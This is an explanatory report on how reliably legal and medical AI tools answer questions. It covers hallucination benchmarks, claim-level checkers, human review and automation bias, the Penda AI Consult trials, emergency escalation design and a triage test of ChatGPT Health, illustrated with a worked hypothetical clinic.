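The first version of the study, a May 2024 preprint, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI rather than with Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI searches only how-to guides and similar articles. According to LawSites, Thomson Reuters objected that this product was not meant for researching primary law. One of the preprint's examples was a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. Ask Practical Law AI answered as if she had, but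 a law firm's knowledge manager put the same question to the Westlaw product and got a correct answer.

The objection was fair, but Thomson Reuters was partly responsible for the problem, because the researchers had asked three times for access to the Westlaw product without success. The company granted access after the preprint appeared, and the researchers included the product in the revised study, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. The Westlaw product was more accurate than Practical Law but hallucinated nearly twice as often.

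LexisNexis said that its own analysis showed a much lower rate, that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than the company did, and that a version released in late April 2024 addressed many of the faults. The new version may well have been better. The objection to the definition is weaker, because a working link doesn't help a lawyer who relies on the false statement of law above it.

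### What newer tests show

These products have changed a great deal since 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. It also describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, although the cases cited were real. One brief isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that people using the newer tools still need to check what a source says.

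Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. On the questions they answered, the legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, but the legal products scored an average of 6 points higher for their sources. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%, although the lawyers may have lost marks for shorter answers.

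Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders are missing from these results. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors withdraw when they expect poor results, the published scores will overstate how well the industry's products perform.

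The best recent test of the two market leaders, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), is much narrower, covering only unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. On its 1,647 yes-or-no questions, Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while always answering yes would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped to build, scored 83%. Westlaw's tool produced 596 false positives, often by citing a law on a related topic, such as deductions for child support when the question concerned food stamps. Lexis+ AI tended instead to miss relevant provisions, finding only 29% of those on the official list.

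Government lawyers had spent more than six months compiling that list, but it was incomplete. When the researchers reviewed STARA's 181 apparent false positives, they found that 135 were real provisions the lawyers had missed. Correcting the list raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not review all of the commercial tools' answers this way, so the 92% is not comparable with the other scores. A clinic that tests its assistant against doctors' answers should likewise review the disagreements before counting them as the assistant's errors.

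### Splitting an answer into claims

A single overall judgment is a crude check on a long draft, which can contain many correct statements and one dangerous mistake. Automated checkers therefore often split an answer into claims and test each one separately, as Fan and colleagues' program did. For example, "Take one 5 mg tablet every morning and stop if you feel dizzy" contains a dose, a frequency, a time of day and a condition for stopping. The checker labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

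The error rate for claims can look far better than the error rate for answers. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight RAG systems this way. On questions about the EU's data protection law, the system with the lowest rate combined keyword search with GPT-5. Only 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim. Its answers averaged about 18 claims, and if each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, the expected share of affected answers would be:

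1 − 0.985¹⁸ ≈ 24%

A product advertised as "98.5% supported" may still put an unsupported claim in one answer in five. A clinic should ask what share of answers contain an unsupported claim, since a patient receives the whole answer.

Das and colleagues also found that the best search method depended on the model. Switching from keywords to embeddings raised the share of GPT-5's answers with an unsupported claim from 20.1% to 36.2%, but lowered GPT-4's from 30.9% to 20.1%. The models are no longer current, but a clinic should still test its search and its model together, and repeat the test if it replaces either.

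### Model judges and fixed rules

A second language model, often called a judge, can label each claim, or ordinary software can do so using fixed rules. A judge can match "twice daily" to "every 12 hours", which means much the same thing. Fixed rules are better for numbers. If a draft includes an instruction to take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets up to six times a day, a program can calculate the daily total of 6,000 mg and compare it with the usual adult limit of 4,000 mg a day. It can also compare a dose with the prescription, or check that a follow-up appointment is in the future.

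*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claims form on which a model swaps two digits and turns €1,234.56 into €1,243.56. The wrong total looks plausible, but a program can catch it because the figure isn't in the document and the items on the form don't add up to it. The program should also check the label beside the number, or it might accept a dose that appears in the patient's record but belongs to another drug. Some facts need to be checked against a live source. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) suggests comparing a stated interest rate with the central bank's latest figure, and a clinic can likewise check answers against its current prescriptions.

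Răduță and colleagues compared both methods on 2,700 answers from older models, in which human readers had marked the hallucinations. Their rules, which matched values to the source and checked sums, reached an AUROC of 0.64 (0.5 is chance), while two model judges reached about 0.85 and 0.84. The rules worked best on text written from structured records, where they caught 95% of the hallucinated answers and 65% of their flags were right. On free-text questions, only 21% of their flags were right. Averaging the rules' score with a judge's did not improve on the judge alone, so a blended score may lose the benefit of the rules where they work well. The clinic would do better to let a failed dose check block a draft, even if the judge gives it a high score.

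### When the checker makes the same mistake

Even a different model can repeat the first model's mistake, for example if the search gave both a convincing but wrong passage.

Demir's experiment lets us estimate how much such errors overlap. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the general models, cited a wrong ruling in 18.4% of items. Demir then accepted its answer only if a second model, pplx-decider, chose the same option. Pplx-decider is a decision model, which gives a probability for each option and doesn't write text. Wrong citations fell to 9.4% of items, and the second model added about 1% to the cost. But 12.7% of items were sent to a person even though the right ruling was on the list, up from 3.0%.

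In the remaining 9.4%, both models had picked the same wrong ruling. On its own, pplx-decider cited a wrong ruling in about 26% of items. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 5% of items (0.184 × 0.26), and they would often have picked different rulings. The overlap was at least about twice what chance would produce, probably because some items were hard for both models. Using a different company's model as the checker helps, but a clinic can't estimate the remaining errors by multiplying the two error rates.

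### A checker for the clinic

Suppose the clinic adds a checker that catches 90% of wrong drafts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The assistant produces 200 wrong drafts and 9,800 good ones a day, so the number of flags is:

(0.90 × 200) + (0.05 × 9,800) = 180 + 490 = 670

Only 180 of the 670 flagged drafts, or 27%, contain real errors, so staff will also review 490 drafts that have nothing wrong with them. The checker misses 20 wrong drafts, which go out among the 9,330 it passes. If staff correct every error it flags, the share of patients who receive a wrong answer still falls from 2% to 0.2%.

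Most flags are false because good drafts outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. The share of false flags would rise if the assistant made fewer errors. If it produced only 100 wrong drafts a day, the same checker would raise 585 flags, of which 15% would be real errors. Reducing the checker's false alarms would lower that share. With the original 200 errors, a checker that wrongly flagged 1% of good drafts would raise 278 flags, of which 65% would be real errors. That 1% rate is a demanding standard for a checker that works claim by claim, because in a draft of 18 claims, a false alarm rate of 0.3% per claim is enough to flag about 5% of good drafts.

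Real checkers face the same trade-off. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had AI agents look for them using legal databases and the web. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were right. Half of the excerpts contained a planted error, but only one in 50 of the clinic's drafts is wrong, so a smaller share of similar agents' flags would probably be right at the clinic.

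The GPT-5 agent found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstatements, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often omit page numbers. Missing documents also caused false alarms. Among 132 correct citations missing from one free database, the GPT-5 agent flagged 25% as errors and an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. The clinic's checker should therefore report "no source found" separately from "contradicts the source", because a missing source may mean only that the index is incomplete, while a contradiction is a good reason to hold the draft.

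The 20 missed errors may be worse than average. A checker that tests only the claims in a draft can't detect mistakes copied from the record, or omissions such as failing to mention calling an ambulance in advice on heartburn.

### Can layered checks give "zero hallucination"?

Răduță and colleagues, who work for the software company FlowX.AI, argue that a system can achieve "zero hallucination" even though its model can't. Their six-layer design answers from approved documents, restricts what the model can do, checks outputs with judges and rules, abstains when evidence is weak, records every step, and monitors quality over time. They say the share of errors that get past every layer is the product of the shares that each layer misses.

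For the clinic, a second checker that also catches 90% of errors would reduce the 20 missed errors to 2, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first checker's. If it caught only half of what the first one missed, 10 would remain. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also wrongly flag about 466 more good drafts, bringing the total to more than 1,100 flags a day, fewer than one in five of which would be real errors.

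In the paper's own results, 24% of answers still contained a hallucination after the rules rejected the half with the least support, down from 35% of all the answers. Răduță and colleagues tested only two kinds of check, not the whole six-layer system, and their account of an insurer using it is invented. They acknowledge that some errors will escape, and use "zero hallucination" to mean a commitment to containing them. Buyers are likely to take the phrase literally, so they should ask how many errors escaped in a test on documents like their own.

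Using several checks is still worthwhile, especially when they rely on different evidence. A dose rule and a model judge are less likely to fail together than two model judges reading the same passage. But each new check has to catch errors that the existing ones miss. The clinic can test this by running the new check on drafts that the existing checks wrongly passed.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

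An assistant saves staff time only if checking its draft is quicker than writing a reply. None of these tests timed both. Vals AI compared how quickly the AI products and the lawyers answered, but did not measure how long it would take to check the answers. Afane and colleagues report that STARA takes about 3.3 hours to survey all 50 states on one question, compared with months of lawyers' work, but that figure excludes the time needed to review its findings. They warn that correcting the commercial tools' errors could cancel out the time those tools save.

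Checking may also take longer as models improve. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each legal document and drew them from less familiar cases, which are harder to verify.

Suppose a nurse at the clinic needs five minutes to write a reply and three to check a draft, and has to write a new reply whenever the draft is wrong. The totals below are for 10,000 messages.

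| Policy | Staff hours a day | Wrong drafts sent unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses write every reply | 833 | 0 |
| Nurses check every draft | 517 | 0 |
| Nurses check only flagged drafts | 49 | 20 |

Checking every draft saves 38% of the time, but the saving disappears if a proper check takes just under five minutes. A draft with ten claims would take about that long if the nurse spent half a minute looking up each one. The product can shorten the check by showing the relevant passage beside each claim, with the dose or date highlighted. Checking only the flagged drafts saves far more time, but the clinic then relies on the checker to find the errors, and 20 patients a day receive a wrong answer that no nurse has read.

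## Human review and its limits

Checking only the flagged drafts limits wrong answers to 20 a day if nurses correct every error they read. But they will miss some, and the number depends on how the clinic organises the work.

Every model makes mistakes. Human review is supposed to make a product safe by having a qualified person, who can recognise those mistakes, approve each output before anyone relies on it. *From authoring to editing*, which discusses trainee doctors' use of AI tools that draft medical notes, points out that this assumes the reviewer is competent and actually reviews the output. Studies of these tools have mostly measured time and workload, so they provide little evidence for either assumption.

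### What a reviewer needs

A competent reviewer knows the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with wrong AI outputs. A nurse who can judge advice about a dressing may not be able to judge advice about chemotherapy, so the clinic should send each flagged draft to someone who knows the field.

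The reviewer also needs evidence to check the output against. According to the same review, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Pathologists can verify it by examining the tissue themselves. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, but pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error in only 12.

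Three minutes may be too little time to check a draft. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn consultations into notes, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, checking the clinic's 670 flagged drafts would take about 50 hours a day instead of 33.5, although a reply to a patient is usually shorter than a consultation note.

A reviewer who finds an error must also have the authority to act on it. If a nurse has to justify every rejected draft to a manager, or has an hourly quota that counts only approvals, approving a doubtful draft is the easiest option.

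Even with all of this, a reviewer may not check carefully when the system is usually right. A nurse who checked every one of the clinic's drafts, at three minutes each, would come across an error about once every two and a half hours.

Human review removes many errors. *For the record* reports that review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, though omissions were harder to spot than mistakes in the text. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), the AI drafts that clinicians chose to use averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for drafts overall. An automated checker counted these errors, so the figures depend on its accuracy. The researchers had expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtler errors of clinical reasoning.

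### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers have studied it for decades in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained that people have limited attention and give less of it to a task that a machine seems to be doing well. This habit is hard to break because it is usually sensible.

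*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The AI was simulated, and its 30% error rate on those 40 mammograms was far higher than the clinic assistant's 2%.

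More recent trials have used real language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations for each case, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

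The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points. That figure is an average over six cases, and only three had wrong recommendations. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the flawed cases was about 28 points. The average also includes doctors who never consulted ChatGPT, since only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. But the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap comes from the benefit of that advice. The trial can't show how much worse doctors did with flawed advice than they would have done alone.

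In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided. They then saw an AI system's answer to each question, with its sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

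Wrong advice was more persuasive when doctors thought a source supported it. When doctors had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, they kept their own in 31 of 48 cases (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. Still, the result complicates the advice to show a passage beside each claim. The passage makes checking faster, but if it only seems to support the claim, it may persuade a nurse to accept an error they would otherwise have caught.

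People are also poor judges of when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked diagnoses before and after using AI. The AI improved the accuracy of 65 students and worsened that of 26, and both groups rated it as more influential than did the students whose accuracy had not changed. A reviewer's sense of having resisted bad advice is therefore weak evidence that they did.

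One trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors simply adopted what the AI wrote. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the assessments from those of doctors who had not. However, the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the assessments.

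### When the AI checks the person

An AI can also check a clinician's decisions for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to do this. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice.

AI Consult runs in the background and checks the record each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means it found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the decision unchanged. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician who heard a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist confirmed. She credited the tool and said she would have missed the defect on any other day.

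*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given an AI decision-support tool to half of the clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which visits had involved AI, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

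The tool helped much less when clinicians ignored it. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and not statistically significant. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as in the comparison group, where clinicians couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians using the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

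These results should be read with caution, partly because OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters judged care from written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes may improve the notes more than the care. Pairs of raters agreed only moderately better than chance on whether a visit contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not significant.

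A later trial in the same network, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the AI's favour, but plausible values ranged from 0.55 to 1.08, so the AI may have had no effect. Expert reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly.

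The two studies are compatible. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so a real reduction in errors may prevent few treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest effects on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI Consult improves the decisions clinicians document, but nobody has shown that it improves patients' health.

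The trial also found the opposite of automation bias. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' response justified in just 28.4% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, this trial offered no incentives to act on the alerts.

### Comparing review designs

Products that handle patient messages most commonly have a clinician approve or edit an AI draft, but the evidence that this saves time is weak. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that needed no response or never got one, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through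 patient portals* found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages in which drafts often ran too long and created more editing work than they saved.

Reviewers might be harder to mislead if they gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources only (75%), but neither did better than the AI alone (87%). Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final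 diagnosis and next steps.

This trial doesn't show which order is safer, because the researchers did not plant errors and the AI was usually right. Seeing advice early helps when the advice is good. In Chanda's study, the doctors answered first and still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. The clearest benefit of answering first is that it shows what the AI changed. The clinic could have the nurse mark a message as urgent or not before the draft appears, which takes seconds, and then investigate any disagreement.

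Alerting reviewers to likely errors has the strongest evidence. Besides the Penda results, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors were told ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. They also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured light beside each recommendation, based on three other models' ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because the same doctors got both the light and the benchmark figure, their effects can't be separated.

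Alerts have two weaknesses. If there are too many, people stop reading them, as Penda found when early versions of AI Consult raised red alerts over missing details of the patient's history. People may also assume all is well when there is no alert. In the Penda study, the doctors on the panel found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's final rating for treatment was green.

The way an AI product explains its reasoning also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several explanation formats, using cases with CT or MRI images. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a report on the experiment, 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Reasoning gives an expert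 something to check, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations can also increase trust in wrong answers.

Double reading, in which two people check the same output, works only if they miss different errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this point about doctors and AI, and it applies equally to two nurses who read the same persuasive draft. The second reader should not see the first one's verdict, because a second opinion formed after seeing the first may add little. In a sample from Everett's trial, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, but in 3% when the AI did.

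A clinic can plant errors in drafts to measure how often its reviewers catch them, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If nurses catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 61% and 79%. Planting four errors a day would provide that sample in 25 days. The software must block these drafts from reaching patients, and staff should know that the test exists. Trials have used planted errors to expose automation bias, but they did not test whether planting errors in daily work keeps reviewers alert.

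The case for workload limits is partly indirect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI support and replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one in 38 (about 7%). Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The analysis was only descriptive, because few assessments remained after filtering. When its queue grows too long, the clinic should delay routine replies instead of expecting nurses to read faster.

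Some products also act for the user. An AI agent might cancel an appointment or send a prescription to a pharmacy, and a wrong action can do harm before anyone reviews it. The usual safeguard is to require a person to confirm first. Trials of AI advice provide only indirect evidence for this safeguard, since nobody in them approved actions. Penda's experience with alerts, however, suggests that confirmation requests should be rare. Suppose the clinic's agent takes 2,000 actions a day, 40 of which cannot be undone. At three minutes each, confirming all 2,000 would take 100 hours, while confirming only those 40 would take two.

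The approval request should state the exact action, including the patient, drug and dose, and the software should carry out only that action. If the agent changes the dose after approval, it must ask again. Often the clinic can make an action reversible instead, for example by holding each cancellation for an hour before releasing the slot.

### What would help the clinic most

Reading 670 flagged drafts at three minutes each takes 33.5 staff hours a day, not counting the time to rewrite the wrong ones. If reviewers catch 70% of the 180 real errors among them, they miss 54. Adding the 20 that the checker never flagged, 74 wrong drafts reach patients each day. The 70% is an assumption, but close to the 65% of cases in which doctors in Chanda's study kept a right answer despite wrong advice.

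| Change | Wrong drafts reaching patients | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 33.5 |
| Checker flags every error | 60 | 34.5 |
| Nurses check all 10,000 drafts | 60 | 500 |
| Second nurse rereads approved drafts and catches half of the remaining errors | 47 | 61 |
| Reviewers catch 90% of flagged errors | 38 | 33.5 |
| Assistant makes half as many errors | 37 | 29 |

Halving the assistant's errors helps most, and raising the nurses' catch rate to 90% helps almost as much. A perfect checker helps much less, because the nurses still miss 30% of the errors it flags. Buying a better checker would be a poor use of money until the clinic knows how many flagged errors its nurses catch.

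Checking every draft would take nurses 15 times as long as checking only the flagged ones and would stop only 14 more errors, provided they stayed as alert. That is doubtful, because only one in 50 of all drafts is wrong, compared with more than one in four of the flagged ones. If nurses caught fewer than 63% of the wrong drafts, more errors would reach patients than if they had checked only the flagged ones.

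The clinic could raise the catch rate by reducing false alarms. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of good drafts instead of 5%, nurses would have 278 drafts to read, and the same 33.5 hours would allow seven minutes for each. More time doesn't guarantee a catch rate of 90%, so the clinic should plant errors in some drafts and measure how many the nurses catch.

Reviewers can also make good drafts worse, as some of Chanda's doctors did with their own answers. If nurses introduced an error into 2% of the 490 good drafts that the checker flagged, about ten more patients a day would get a wrong answer.

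### Why case-by-case review misses bias

A nurse who approves drafts one at a time can't be the safeguard against bias, because each draft may be acceptable by itself. For example, a nurse who read only the Hindi answers in Wong's experiment might have found nothing to correct.

Where bias takes the form of extra errors for one group, review that works equally well for everyone reduces the errors but doesn't change the ratio between the groups' error rates. Suppose again that the clinic's larger group of patients gets 135 wrong drafts a day in 9,000 messages and the smaller group gets 65 in 1,000. If the checker and nurses work equally well for both groups, 37% of the errors get through, 50 in the larger group and 24 in the smaller. The error rates fall to about 0.6% and 2.4%, but patients in the smaller group are still more than four times as likely to receive a wrong answer. If nurses caught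 only half of the flagged errors in the smaller group, perhaps because they know that group's language less well, the group's error rate would be 3.6%.

Reviewers may also absorb the model's bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

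Nurses can still supply useful evidence by recording what they changed and why, so an audit team can compare corrections across groups. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, propose a similar division of work, in which reviewers handle risky outputs and supervisors look for patterns in the totals. They have built the design but have not reported tests with users. Corrections would not reveal a bias that the nurses share, so the clinic still needs the group comparisons and counterfactual tests.

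### Review in name only

Jerry and colleagues observe that many systems treat oversight as a single approval step that gives the reviewer little insight into how the system works and little power to intervene. Suppose the clinic assigns one nurse to review all 670 flagged drafts in an eight-hour shift. The nurse has 43 seconds per draft, enough to read it but not to open the record, yet the clinic can still tell patients that a professional approves every flagged answer.

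A high approval rate can show that reviewers are missing errors, but only when compared with the expected number of errors. If nurses read every draft, they should approve about 98% of them. Among the flagged drafts, 27% are wrong, so a nurse who approves 95% of these rejects at most 34 and lets through at least 146 of the 180 errors.

Nominal review mainly serves to place blame. When a patient comes to harm, the log shows the nurse's name and the time of approval, but not the manager who allowed 43 seconds per draft. The nurse may face discipline for missing an error that almost anyone would have missed at that speed, while the clinic keeps the same staffing and product. To make such failures traceable, the clinic should also log the time available for each review and the evidence shown on the screen. If it can't staff the review properly, it should let the assistant draft replies to fewer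 kinds of message.

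## Recognising emergencies and handing over to people

About 100 of the clinic's 10,000 daily messages describe an emergency, such as a heart attack, and these patients can't wait three hours for a carefully reviewed reply. The assistant has to recognise these messages as they arrive and escalate them, which means passing the case to a person or service able to deal with it.

### What an escalation consists of

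An escalation has six parts. The table illustrates them with the example of a patient who writes at 2 a.m. that their chest has felt tight for an hour.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Takes the message out of the normal queue | A rule about chest symptoms, or the model's own rating |
| Message to the patient | Tells them what to do now | "Call an ambulance now. Don't wait to hear from us." |
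| Recipient | Takes over the case | The ambulance service, and the clinic's on-call nurse |
| Information passed on | Saves the recipient from starting again | The patient's own words, heart history, medicines and phone number |
| Time limit | Moves the case on if nobody responds | Two minutes, then the on-call doctor |
| Confirmation | Shows that someone has the case | The nurse accepts it by name |

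The message to the patient matters most because it can work even if every later step fails. It is also the only message that should not wait for a nurse's approval. Clinicians can write it in advance, so the model only has to select it, and a needless warning usually does less harm than a delay.

The person taking over a case should get the patient's own words as well as the model's summary, because a model can summarise a case well and still misjudge it. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), two critical care clinicians rated an AI triage tool's output for 40 emergency cases. Its handover notes scored 5.94 out of 6 for following the standard format. Yet in a larger set of 10,030 cases, the tool's urgency rating matched the hospital's only 57% of the time.

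The clinic should treat a case as open until a named person confirms that they have accepted it. Software can report that it delivered an alert or that someone opened it, but a nurse may open an alert and then turn to another patient.

### Combining rules with the model's judgement

A fixed rule escalates every message that meets a stated condition, such as a blood pressure above 180/120 with loss of vision. It gives the same result every time, and clinicians can read and correct it. But a rule that looks for "chest pain" will miss "there's an elephant sitting on my chest" and will escalate "my father had chest pain in 1998". A language model can usually interpret both sentences correctly, but its answers are less predictable.

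Adding rules to a model can make it less safe. Heerschap and colleagues compared a model given only instructions with a version that also used rules. The version with rules was more consistent, giving each of 40 cases the same rating in all 20 repeats. However, it rated 29.8% of the 10,030 cases as less urgent than the hospital had, compared with 13.1% for the model alone. It rated 45% of patients in the most urgent category at least two levels too low, while the model alone did so for about 2%. This was one poor set of rules, and not all rules are necessarily harmful, but the result shows that rules can override a better judgement.

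The clinic can avoid this by letting rules raise the urgency of a message but never lower it, so the assistant escalates if either the rules or the model detects an emergency. If the model detects 90 of the 100 daily emergencies and the rules catch half of the ten it misses, together they catch 95. But false alarms also accumulate, so if the model wrongly escalates 4% of the other 9,900 messages and the rules add another 1%, nurses receive 495 false alarms a day.

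### A test of ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask about their health. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

They wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variations of each of the 60 versions, for a total of 960 prompts. The variations changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance.

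The prompt asked for a short explanation and one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. It told the model to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Three doctors had used clinical guidelines to set the right level for each vignette. The table covers the half of the vignettes that had a single right level.

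| Right level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency room | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

Under-triage, or rating a case as less urgent than it is, is more dangerous than over-triage. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, choosing option C every time. It also over-triaged 83 of the 128 cases that patients could have managed at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency room.

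Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, the model identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The other five misses involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. All five came from the version with laboratory results, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables. Some of the model's explanations described the normal potassium and creatinine results as reassuring, although neither rules out the emergency. When the same patient described only symptoms, the model chose the emergency room all 16 times.

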